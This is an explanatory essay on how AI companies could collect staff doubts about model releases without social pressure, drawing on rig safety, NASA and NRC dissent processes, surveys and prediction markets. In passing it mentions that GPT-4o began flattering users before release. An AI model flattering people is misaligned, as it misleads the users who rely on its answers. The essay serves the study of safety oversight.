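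Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010) quotes the finding that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on matters "within the immediate control of the rig". But some workers blamed unreliable equipment on "drilling priorities taking precedence over planned maintenance", according to Harper's Magazine's *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010), and the rig had not been in dry dock in its nine years of service.

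The crew were also much less willing to report their own mistakes. Only 46.3 per cent felt they could report a risky situation they had caused without facing reprisal, according to a summary of the survey obtained by CNN (Chernoff, 2010). The workers blamed this fear more on managers on shore than on their supervisors on the rig. The New York Times reported that many of them had entered fake data in the company's safety-tracking system, which gave Transocean a distorted picture of the rig.

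Transocean got useful answers by asking which concerns people felt able to raise and who would have to act on them. Asking only whether people felt able to raise concerns would have produced a reassuring answer. Even the useful answers did not predict the explosion, which investigators traced to a failed cement seal in the well and a pressure test that the crew and BP's staff misread. The fear of reprisals concerned other matters, such as dropped objects.

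AI companies can create the same sense of futility by the way they receive complaints. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against whatever employees reported. An employee who doubted a safeguard could reasonably expect that team to think first about liability.

Silence in a meeting is therefore weak evidence that the people there are confident. Suppose five of them have serious doubts and each has a 20 per cent chance of speaking up. If they decide independently, all five will stay silent 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). In practice they watch each other, as Asch's students did, so complete silence is probably more common.

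### When almost everyone signs

The same pressures can make people express a view more strongly than they hold it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and he returned within days. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, The Irish Times, 2023).

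Employees had a good deal of money at stake when 97 per cent of them backed the letter, so it may have overstated their confidence in Altman. They were about to sell shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without him. According to Sohail's summary of a Business Insider report, one employee thought Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars depended on his return. Others told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign and that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff.

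The letter did not commit its signatories to resigning, so they could easily bluff. They said only that they "may choose to resign", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, also signed, thereby demanding his own resignation.

Refusing to sign became harder as the list of signatures grew. The five-hundredth signature put little extra pressure on the board, but by the end of Monday only 23 names were missing, and anyone could work out whose they were. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, recalled pressure to do so. He agreed that the board should resign and objected only to details of the letter, so his missing signature did not mean he supported the board. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, argues that if most of those who refused had left within six months, many of their colleagues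 had probably signed out of fear. That is plausible, though people who disagreed with the company's direction would also have been more likely to leave by choice.

This doesn't mean that most of the staff secretly wanted Altman gone. Many clearly admired him, and the board had given them little explanation for dismissing him. The letter showed that nearly everyone preferred his return to the likely collapse of the company, but not who signed out of devotion to him and who signed to protect their shares.

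Pressure can also exaggerate alarm. "Doomer" may be an insult in much of Silicon Valley, but on a safety team whose leaders talk openly about extinction, it may be more awkward to say that the danger is overblown. An employee there could sign a public warning, or give a higher probability of disaster than she believes, for much the same reasons that others kept quiet at Boeing. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but because it can happen, a long list of signatures is weak evidence of how strongly the signers hold the view.

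## How can doubts be collected without social pressure?

In November 2023, OpenAI employees with mixed feelings about Sam Altman could either sign the letter calling for his return or be among the few who didn't. A private survey would have let them say how strongly they held each view. But a company can spoil a survey, for example by asking the wrong people or by waiting until it has announced the launch.

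### Whom to ask

The company should list everyone with relevant knowledge of the model and ask all of them about their doubts. Volunteers tend to be people with strong feelings, and managers may choose people they find easy to work with. Someone outside the project can compile the list from records of who trained the model, tested it, built its safeguards or handled its incidents. The list should include contractors and people who recently left the project, since some may have left because of what they saw.

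The size of the list also shows how much the missing answers could matter. If 40 of 60 people reply and four have serious doubts, the company could report that 10 per cent of respondents have serious doubts. The true share among all 60 could be from 7 per cent, if none of the 20 who didn't reply has such doubts, to 40 per cent, if all of them do.

Few people know every part of a model, so each question needs a "don't know enough to say" option, which the company should count separately. If 50 of the 60 choose it for a question about the biology filter, the committee learns that few people have looked at that filter.

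### What to ask

"Are you confident that this model is safe to release?" is a poor question. One person may say yes because she expects only minor incidents, while another says no because he expects the same minor incidents. A more useful version would be:

"Suppose we release version 3.2 to all paying customers with the safeguards on the attached list. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the outside incident panel will confirm within 90 days that at least one customer got past the biology filter and obtained help the panel rates as serious?"

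The new question defines the event, the period and the population, and specifies who will decide whether the event happened. Respondents type a number, which avoids the problem METR found with Anthropic's survey, where the lowest option covered everything below 50 per cent.

A precise question only collects doubts about the harm it mentions. A question about biology, for example, would not have revealed that GPT-4o had begun to flatter people. The survey therefore also needs an open question, such as "What have you seen this version do that you cannot explain?"

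Some researchers object to asking for probabilities at all. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys asking AI researchers for the probability of a catastrophe hide the uncertainty and diversity of their views. They also cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than people one step removed. This is a good objection to asking for the probability of extinction, but a weaker one to asking about one filter over 90 days, because the engineer has some evidence. Even then, an answer of 5 per cent doesn't show whether she had good evidence or guessed.

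One remedy is to ask for more than one number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. Two engineers might both give a best guess of 5 per cent, one with a range of 4 to 6 and the other with a range of 1 to 40. The wider range suggests another test may be worth running before the release.

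### When to ask

A company should ask staff about their doubts before it fixes a launch date. OpenAI invited employees to the GPT-4o launch party before safety testing had begun, so anyone who raised a doubt after that was threatening colleagues' plans as well as criticising a model.

If the company asks too early, though, people will judge a version it never releases. Some of Anthropic's respondents had based their opinion of Opus 4.6 partly on an earlier version. A reasonable compromise is to freeze a release candidate, survey the staff, and ask again if the model or its safeguards change much. A survey before internal deployment has to rely on a smaller group, because only the trainers and testers will have used the model.

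Everyone should also answer before the team meets to discuss the release. The students in Asch's experiments made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately, even after hearing the majority's answers. If 15 people reply after hearing the chief scientist's opinion, the company may learn little more than what the chief scientist thinks.

### Who holds the answers and what they publish

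Managers should not see individual answers, so an outside body, such as a university group or an auditor, should collect and keep them. Anthropic could follow up with five of its 16 respondents only because it knew who they were. An outside body could give each respondent a code and pass on the company's questions without revealing names. It should also question some of the people who gave reassuring answers, because if it questions only those who expressed doubts, any corrections will make the results more reassuring.

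Using an outside body to collect the answers has weaknesses too. The company probably pays that body, which may want to please the company so that it is hired again. A court could order the body to hand over the answers, so it should delete the link between codes and names as soon as the follow-up is finished. It also needs enough technical knowledge to recognise an important comment, and good security, because a candid answer may reveal how to break a safeguard.

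The company should decide what to publish before it sees the results. At a minimum, outsiders need the exact questions, how many people the company invited, how many replied, the spread of first answers, and any changes after follow-up. Comments that would help an attacker can stay private.

Publishing the answers can distort them. An employee with a large shareholding may hesitate to write "30 per cent" if the figure could appear in a newspaper the next week. Showing the full results to the release committee immediately and to the public later, in the system card, would reduce this pressure a little but not remove it.

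### Anonymous surveys in small teams

Removing names protects people well in a survey of thousands but poorly in a survey of 16. If a report divides 16 people by four teams and three levels of seniority, the 12 groups average 1.3 people each.

Totals can also reveal individual answers. Suppose a company reports that three of its 16 respondents had doubts, and elsewhere that two of the 15 outside the security team did. Readers can then infer that the one security engineer was the third. If a report shows that all six members of a team expressed doubts, their manager knows how each of them answered, even if the forms were anonymous.

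Comments are even harder to disguise, because colleagues recognise each other's phrases and know who ran which test. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews with 19 people who prepare or review safety cases and similar arguments. The researchers replaced names with numbers and adopted a rule of reporting very small counts only as "two or fewer", because people in this small community might know each other's positions. But the paper labels quotations with the participants' numbers, so a reader can collect all the quotations from participant P02. P02's organisation made a safety case for each release, found about 25 new problems by a particular method, and employed the only interviewee with a favourable view of numerical confidence. A former colleague could perhaps guess who P02 was.

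An outside body can reduce these risks by paraphrasing comments, publishing no results for groups smaller than about ten, and checking that nobody can work out those results by subtracting one published figure from another. For a team of six, the body would do better to interview people from several teams and report their concerns together. The committee would then know less about where a problem lies, which may be the detail it most needs.

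### Pre-mortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Once the team has heard the plan, the leader says that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down possible reasons, especially those they would normally be too tactful to mention. Each person then reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they continue until the list is complete. The manager later uses the list to improve the plan.

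The exercise makes criticism easier because the leader has asked for it, so someone who finds a good reason for failure is being helpful. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had been silent during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

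Evidence for the method is fairly thin. Klein cites 1989 research as showing that people become 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for an outcome if they imagine it has already happened. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the participants produced about 30 per cent more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess their quality.

Collins also describes two later experiments. In 2010, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that it had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. In 2016, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Teams that held a pre-mortem found more risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and were better at finding serious risks that the planners of the real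 project had missed. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 pre-mortems held at the Savannah River nuclear site over almost eight years and also judged the technique favourably, though the site was already keen on it.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. A pre-mortem would presumably lower confidence in a sound plan too, so a company should ask people privately for their probability estimates before the pre-mortem. It can ask again afterwards and keep both sets of answers.

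People in a pre-mortem still read their reasons aloud in front of their manager, and may leave out the most serious one. An outside facilitator could collect the sheets and read everything out. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in government, add that news of the exercise may leak and that some participants may use it to weaken or delay a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record. The same approach would protect the staff of an AI company, but a release committee could not later check whether anyone had dealt with their concerns.

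### Delphi rounds and structured expert judgement

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts respond to each other's arguments without knowing whose they are. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) outlines the usual steps. Each expert privately estimates a probability and writes down the reasons. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary of the estimates, including the reasons for unusual ones. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle.

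Answers in a Delphi study are anonymous, so a junior engineer can disagree with a director without either of them knowing it. But a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, and a US government study of the risks at five nuclear plants, published in 1990, needed several hundred experts over several years. AI companies now release models too often to run studies this long before each release.

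*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a method called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts study the evidence and make a first estimate alone, with written reasons. They then discuss their disagreements and make a second estimate alone, and the organisers combine the results. Nobody has to agree with the others. The companion study on cybersecurity took weeks or months, but a single risk model could require 50 estimates from each expert. A company that asked five well-chosen questions could probably finish in a few days.

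IDEA's discussion stage can bring back the pressure that the private estimates removed, particularly if it takes place in a meeting. An anonymous written discussion would help, although on a small team, teammates may still recognise someone from their reasons.

Combining the estimates can also hide the most important one. Suppose five engineers put the risk of a serious incident at 1, 2, 2, 5 and 30 per cent. The median is 2 per cent and the mean is 8 per cent. The 2025 study used the median for the first round to limit the effect of extreme answers, which is sensible if an extreme answer is usually a mistake. But the engineer who wrote 30 may be the only one who has seen a particular test fail. A release committee should see all five numbers and find out why that engineer wrote 30 before averaging them.

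### Randomised response

Randomised response protects people even if somebody sees their individual answers. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for questions that people tend to evade. His version used a spinner, but coins work equally well.

Suppose the question is "Do you think the risk of a serious incident is above 5 per cent?" Each person privately tosses two coins. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, they give the opposite of their true answer. Otherwise they answer truthfully. A manager who sees a "yes" cannot tell whether the person has that doubt or the coins reversed a "no".

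The company can still estimate the overall share of doubters. Let *p* be the probability of a truthful answer, here 0.75, and let *π* be the true share of doubters. The expected share of "yes" answers is

λ = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*)

Rearranging this gives

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If 40 per cent say yes, the estimate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.5, or 30 per cent.

The protection is only partial. If 30 per cent of the staff have doubts, someone who says yes has a 56 per cent chance of being a doubter (0.3 × 0.75 / 0.40), and someone who says no has a 12.5 per cent chance. The protection also weakens each time the company repeats the question, because a person who says yes nearly every time probably has doubts. If *p* were closer to one half, each answer would reveal less, but the estimate would be less precise, and at exactly one half the answers would contain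 no information.

The coins add a lot of noise. With *n* people, the standard error of the estimate, roughly the size of a typical error, is

√(λ(1 − λ)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1)

In this example, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 200 people and 24 with 16. With 16 people, an estimate of 30 per cent is compatible with almost nobody having doubts or with three-quarters of the team having them. The estimate can also be negative. If none of the 16 had doubts, there would be a 40 per cent chance of three or fewer yes answers, and three would give an estimate of −12.5 per cent.

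A direct question may therefore work better in a small team, even if some people lie. The table shows the typical error of each method, in percentage points, assuming that 30 per cent of staff have doubts and that half of those would deny it if asked directly.

| People asked | Randomised response | Direct question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 24 | 17 |
| 50 | 14 | 16 |
| 200 | 7 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 15 |

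On these assumptions, randomised response becomes the better method at about 37 people. Surveying more people barely improves the results of the direct question, because most of the error comes from people lying. The coin method's advantage also depends on people following the instructions. Some employees may refuse to write "yes" about a model they trust, which would make the estimate too low.

Randomised response works best for a company-wide question such as "Has anyone pressed you to change a safety judgement?" It can show that a problem is common, but the outside body can't ask a particular person to explain their answer, because coin tosses may have determined it.

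### Rewarding honest probabilities

Confidentiality removes some reasons to lie, and a proper scoring rule adds a reason to be honest. It is a way of marking forecasts that gives people the best expected mark for stating what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single event, it is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

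Suppose an engineer believes there is a 20 per cent chance of an incident. If she reports 20 per cent, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If she reports 5 per cent to please her manager, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.18. In general, someone who believes the probability is *q* but reports *r* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*², which is lowest when *r* = *q*.

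Scoring works for weather forecasts because forecasters always find out whether it rained. If a committee blocks a release, nobody finds out whether the model would have caused an incident, so nobody can score the forecasts. This can also encourage staff to exaggerate risks. Suppose the committee blocks any release to which staff give more than a 20 per cent risk. An engineer who believes the risk is 15 per cent expects a score of about 0.13 (lower is better) if she says so. If she says 40 per cent and thereby gets the release blocked, she receives no score.

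Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even when releases go ahead. If the true risk is 5 per cent per release, a forecaster who always says 5 per cent will eventually score better than one who always says 1 per cent. But it would take about 475 releases for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance (twice its standard error).

Lorenz and Fritz also study risks that nobody can observe directly, so they test their forecasters on related questions that can be answered. A company could do the same by asking staff whether outside testers will break a filter within a week, or what share of planted attacks a monitor will catch. It would get those results whether or not it released the model. An engineer who forecasts them well deserves some extra attention when she worries about the release, although she may still be poor at judging disasters.

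In 2004, Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method that can score answers without a known outcome. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than the group predicted, and people also earn points for accurate predictions. The method relies on the fact that people tend to treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think, so doubters expect more doubt among their colleagues than confident people do.

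If 30 per cent of staff report doubts when the group's average prediction was 20 per cent, each doubter scores the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or about 0.41, and each confident person scores the logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or about −0.13. Prelec, who uses a geometric average of the predictions, showed that honesty is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and its members start from similar assumptions.

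Sixteen colleagues with different information do not fit those conditions well. The truth serum also rewards sincerity rather than accuracy, so a team that sincerely shared a mistake would score no worse for it. A few points are also unlikely to outweigh the fear of losing one's job. The prediction question is still worth including without the scoring. If 30 per cent of staff have doubts and most of them think only 10 per cent do, the company has found one reason why people keep quiet in meetings.

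### Betting inside companies

An internal prediction market lets employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a project finishes on time is trading at 70 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 70 per cent. Traders can profit by correcting a price they think is wrong, so a market rewards people for contradicting the official forecast.

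*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Google's were open to all its employees, and 1,465 people traded in them between 2005 and 2007. At Ford, market forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25 per cent lower than the company expert's forecasts. That comparison covered only six car models over 13 weeks, and a gap that large could have arisen by chance about one time in ten. At Google, market forecasts of demand had an error 27 per cent lower than forecasts derived from ranges set by the company's experts. Microsoft also ran markets on whether projects would finish on time, but the paper gives no figures for their accuracy.

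Google's traders were too optimistic, mainly about whether projects would finish on schedule. Contracts that paid out if a project finished on time traded roughly 24 percentage points too high, after allowing for another pricing error. Traders showed no clear optimism about product quality or demand. Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades and tended to take the optimistic side. Experienced software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. New employees were more optimistic than others. Prices for good outcomes rose by three or four points after a day on which Google's shares gained 2 per cent.

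The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the period. Successful traders were more likely to keep trading, and they tended to bet against the optimism. A company that surveyed its staff only once, shortly before its first big launch, would give them no such chance to learn.

Prediction markets don't make their traders independent. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other traded in very similar ways.

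Google's managers sometimes reacted well to unfavorable market prices. After the company had failed to hire a senior executive for six quarters in a row, traders bet that it would fail again. A manager told a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." The company then changed its plans and made the hire the next quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had markets shut down or restricted after the markets forecast problems with projects, one of which became a well-known disaster.

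A market on whether a model will cause serious harm would have further problems. An employee could make money from an accident and might be able to cause one. If the company blocked the release, it could cancel the trades and return the stakes, but nobody would learn whether the price had been right. Prices could also reveal information that would move the company's shares, which is why Google ran no markets on topics such as its advertising revenue. Markets are better suited to routine questions that can be settled quickly, such as whether a monitoring system will be ready by the date in the release plan. Google's experience suggests paying particular attention when a project's own team starts betting against it.

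### Confidence in AI safety cases

Since 2025, several researchers have tried to estimate confidence in individual claims in an AI safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that a model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole, a reader would need to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be about 70 per cent.

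These figures assume that the components are independent, and a case with several separate arguments for the same claim could justify more confidence. But a full safety case has many more than seven components, and few engineers could tell whether they were 99.3 or 98 per cent sure of something. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so could improve the safety case.

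Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods for assessing confidence, and only two had used them on a real system. Some warned that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because managers might trust it. Only six described using any assessment of confidence, numerical or not, to support a decision to deploy a system.

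The interviewees preferred review by colleagues, which all 19 had used, and a systematic search for "defeaters" (reasons an argument might be wrong), which 12 had used. P02's organisation found its 25 or so new problems through such a search, and could not easily fix around 12 of them. A month earlier, the same staff would probably have given a mistakenly high confidence score.

Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing the human experts in a Delphi study with language models, which made the estimates easier to reproduce. Lorenz and Fritz tested that idea more thoroughly. They gave panels of five simulated experts the results of various AI agents on three hacking benchmarks and asked them to predict a result they had not seen. With the two most advanced models, the predictions were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the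 true result only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Simulated experts have no shares or careers to protect, so their estimates could be a useful comparison. If a panel of them estimates a risk at 2 per cent and the company's engineers estimate it at 15, the engineers may know something that is missing from the documents. The panel can't replace the engineers, because it has only written evidence to work from. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the simulated experts' predictions became useless.

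Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) later proposed a way to handle doubts that nobody can yet quantify. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, they ask the decision-maker to record any "felt unease" about the safety case. The unease prompts a search for its cause, such as an unexamined assumption or an awkward fact that somebody has played down. If the unease remains after the search, it becomes a formal objection to the safety case, and if it disappears, that is recorded too.

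Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company and have not yet tested it with real decision-makers. They wrote the rule on unease for the person who approves the release, who may have more reasons than anyone to feel comfortable, but it could apply equally to staff. The OpenAI testers who found the flattering version of GPT-4o slightly off could have recorded that feeling, and the company would then have had to find its cause or list it as an open objection before the release.

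## How do other fields give engineers' doubts formal force?

A company can record an engineer's doubts and still release the product. Governments and manufacturers have sometimes given such doubts more force. The table lists six arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who can object | What an objection triggers | Who can override it | What record remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
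| Poll of atomic scientists, 1945 | Scientists whom their section chiefs asked | Nothing | Nobody needs to | A secret tally |
| Dissent processes at NASA and the US nuclear regulator | Any employee | A review and a documented decision | Senior managers | A case file, sometimes public |
| Vote at a shuttle launch review, 2006 | Senior officials, including the safety chief | A decision at the top of NASA | The administrator | A signed certificate with the objectors' notes |
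| Stop-work authority on US offshore rigs | Anyone on the rig | An immediate halt | The person in overall charge, once the danger has passed | A written decision to resume |
| The cord in Toyota's factories | Any worker on the line | Help within seconds, then a halt if the problem remains | The team leader | A log of stoppages |
| Certifiers inside US aircraft companies | Engineers approved by the regulator | The approval stays unsigned | The regulator | The certification file |

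### A poll without consequences

In July 1945 Arthur Compton, who directed the atomic bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, had Farrington Daniels ask its scientists how the United States should use the new weapon. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff, and each voter put a number in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled.

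| Option | Votes |
| --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 (15%) |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 (46%) |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 (26%) |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 (11%) |
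| Keep it secret and do not use it in this war | 3 (2%) |

These figures can be summarised in very different ways. Seventy-two per cent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before full use, but 87 per cent chose an option that eventually allowed full use. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition* calls the 87 per cent figure a manipulation, though it is the correct total for the first three options. The most popular option was vague, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could have meant bombing an empty forest or a naval base.

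The poll also came too late. According to *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002), the committee advising the secretary of war agreed on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. On 16 June a panel of four scientists told the government that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", according to *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016). Compton was one of the four, so he had already advised against the option most of his staff later chose. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the poll results until 1 August and then had them filed. President Truman never saw them, and the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

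The scientists were confident that the bomb would work. Their opinion was about war and diplomacy, and the government could reasonably have preferred other advice on those subjects. But nobody was required to consider their opinion, or even to confirm receiving it.

### Dissent that somebody must answer

After it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its staff a formal way to object. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is not in NASA's best interests and is important enough for higher managers to review promptly. Specialists in engineering, safety or health guide the objection through the process. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, managers must document their decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it in the project's records. The dissenter can then appeal, level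 by level, up to NASA's administrator.

Employees have also used the process for disputes it can hardly settle. Flying magazine reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former employees sent the interim administrator a letter of formal dissent against "rapid and wasteful changes" imposed by the White House. A manager can answer an objection to a valve by testing it, but an engineering review could not have resolved the objections in this letter.

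The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar system and has published more about how it works. An employee can file a "non-concurrence" against a draft, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has adopted. Under a 2023 directive (NRC, 2023), a panel of employees who know the subject reviews each differing opinion. A senior manager then decides and must give the filer reasons. The filer can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, its commissioners. The directive forbids reprisals.

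Differing professional opinions are rare. The NRC (2014) counted 28 in about ten years, though the agency makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. Non-concurrences are more common, with between 12 and 22 a year from 2014 to 2017, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*.

For its 2014 assessment, the agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there. Nine replied, and all nine said that managers had heard their views. Seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award. The agency did not survey filers who had left, who may well have been less satisfied.

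Other evidence on retaliation is more worrying. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) quoted Senator Edward Markey, who said that a growing number of NRC whistleblowers felt they were "systematically retaliated against" when they reported problems. An internal study, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), cites a 2010 audit in which the agency's inspector general confirmed that several people's scores had fallen in the rating period just after they filed, but could not show that filing was the reason. In a 2015 survey of all staff, about 15 per cent said they would not use either process, and 82 per cent of those feared negative consequences. The study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years, but it suggests that people who suffer reprisals may be afraid to report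 them.

The NRC blacked out what filers of differing opinions said about retaliation before releasing its reprisal study, because there were so few of them. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) published the missing page, which came from a confidential source. All of the filers who answered in 2016 said that they had suffered for filing, but Lochbaum concedes that "all" could mean one person. With so few people using the process, there is little evidence that it is safe to use.

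It was also slow. The agency allowed 135 business days, more than six months, to resolve a differing professional opinion, and sometimes took longer. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. Reviewers now set aside their other work, and a screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety. Two trial cases, both non-concurrences, averaged 7.5 days.

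Former NRC officials had asked for something like this at a workshop described by Lutz and Cole (2025) in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*. They wanted to keep the dissent processes but match the effort to the safety significance of the issue. That is sensible, since an answer that takes six months will often come too late to be useful. The risk is that somebody must judge how important a doubt is before anyone has investigated it. Boeing's engineers asked the right question about MCAS, but their colleagues thought the system's effect was small. A screening tool that relied on the same belief would have given their question a low priority.

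The NRC now handles about ten cases a year or fewer across both processes, compared with 27 in 2017. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, a review for the agency, warns against reading much into such numbers. They may fall because staff are settling more disagreements informally or because staff have given up. Harrison also compared the NRC with NASA, which had no measure of how its process performed beyond questions in staff surveys, and with the US Food and Drug Administration, where a manager who decides against a recommendation must write a memo explaining why. The FDA's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible.

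### Two votes against a launch

In June 2006, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no-go" on launching the shuttle Discovery on mission STS-121. They were worried about the ice-frost ramps, foam that insulated 37 metal brackets on the external fuel tank. A larger piece of foam from another part of the tank had destroyed Columbia. Engineers had tried a new ramp design, but it failed in a wind tunnel.

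Harwood (2006), in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*, explains that NASA had rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", meaning that foam from the ramps would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a system in that category. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) quotes a group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres who, like the two officials, considered the risk unacceptable.

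O'Connor and Scolese wanted NASA to fix the ramps before it flew. But they thought the foam threatened the shuttle rather than its crew, because astronauts in a damaged shuttle could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue mission arrived. Each added a handwritten note beside his vote saying that he did not object to the flight going ahead. O'Connor told reporters that he had been "no go. Period", but that he was not going to "lie down in the flame trench" over it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, he had voted no partly to make sure the decision went to the administrator, Michael Griffin.

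Griffin thought the rating was too severe. NASA also needed the shuttles to finish the space station before they retired in 2010. He accepted some risk of losing a shuttle, and with it the whole programme, but did not believe he was putting the crew at risk. He had largely made up his mind before the review. SpaceNews reports that he had announced in April that the shuttle would fly with the old ramps. Because he attended the review himself, the objectors were already at the last level of appeal when they voted.

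Discovery took off on 4 July and returned safely, but one safe flight is almost no evidence about who was right. Suppose "probable" meant an even chance of a catastrophe in 100 flights. The risk on each flight would then be about 0.7 per cent, and 99.3 per cent of flights would avoid one. If the true risk were ten times lower, 99.93 per cent would. A safe return is about equally likely on either view, so it should shift the odds between them by less than 1 per cent. Over the 17 or so flights that NASA still planned, a 0.7 per cent risk per flight adds up to about 11 per cent, which is serious, but all the flights would still probably avoid a catastrophe.

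The dispute was also partly about how much risk to a shuttle was worth taking to finish the station, and a safe landing could not settle that question. The process did at least bring the objection to the person who made the decision, which had not happened before the Challenger launch. The possibility of an override may also have made it easier to object. O'Connor could vote no without grounding the shuttle by himself, and a safety chief with an absolute veto might have been more hesitant to use it.

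### Powers to stop the work

Since 2013, US rules have required companies that drill offshore to let everyone on a rig, including contractors, stop work that poses an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a stop-work order must obey at once. The person with ultimate authority on the rig can restart the work after deciding that the danger has passed, and must put that decision in writing.

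Those rules came after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, but the rig's crew already had stop-work authority under company policy. That authority only helps if someone suspects danger, and nobody used it to halt the job after the misread pressure test because they thought the well was safe.

There seem to be no good national figures on how often rig workers stop a job. In a large survey that Ragain and colleagues described in Drilling Contractor magazine in 2011, workers said they spoke up about only two in five of the unsafe acts they saw. Stopping a job is harder than speaking up, so workers presumably do it less often. Rigs are very expensive to run, and a worker who halts one over a false alarm will be unpopular with the crew.

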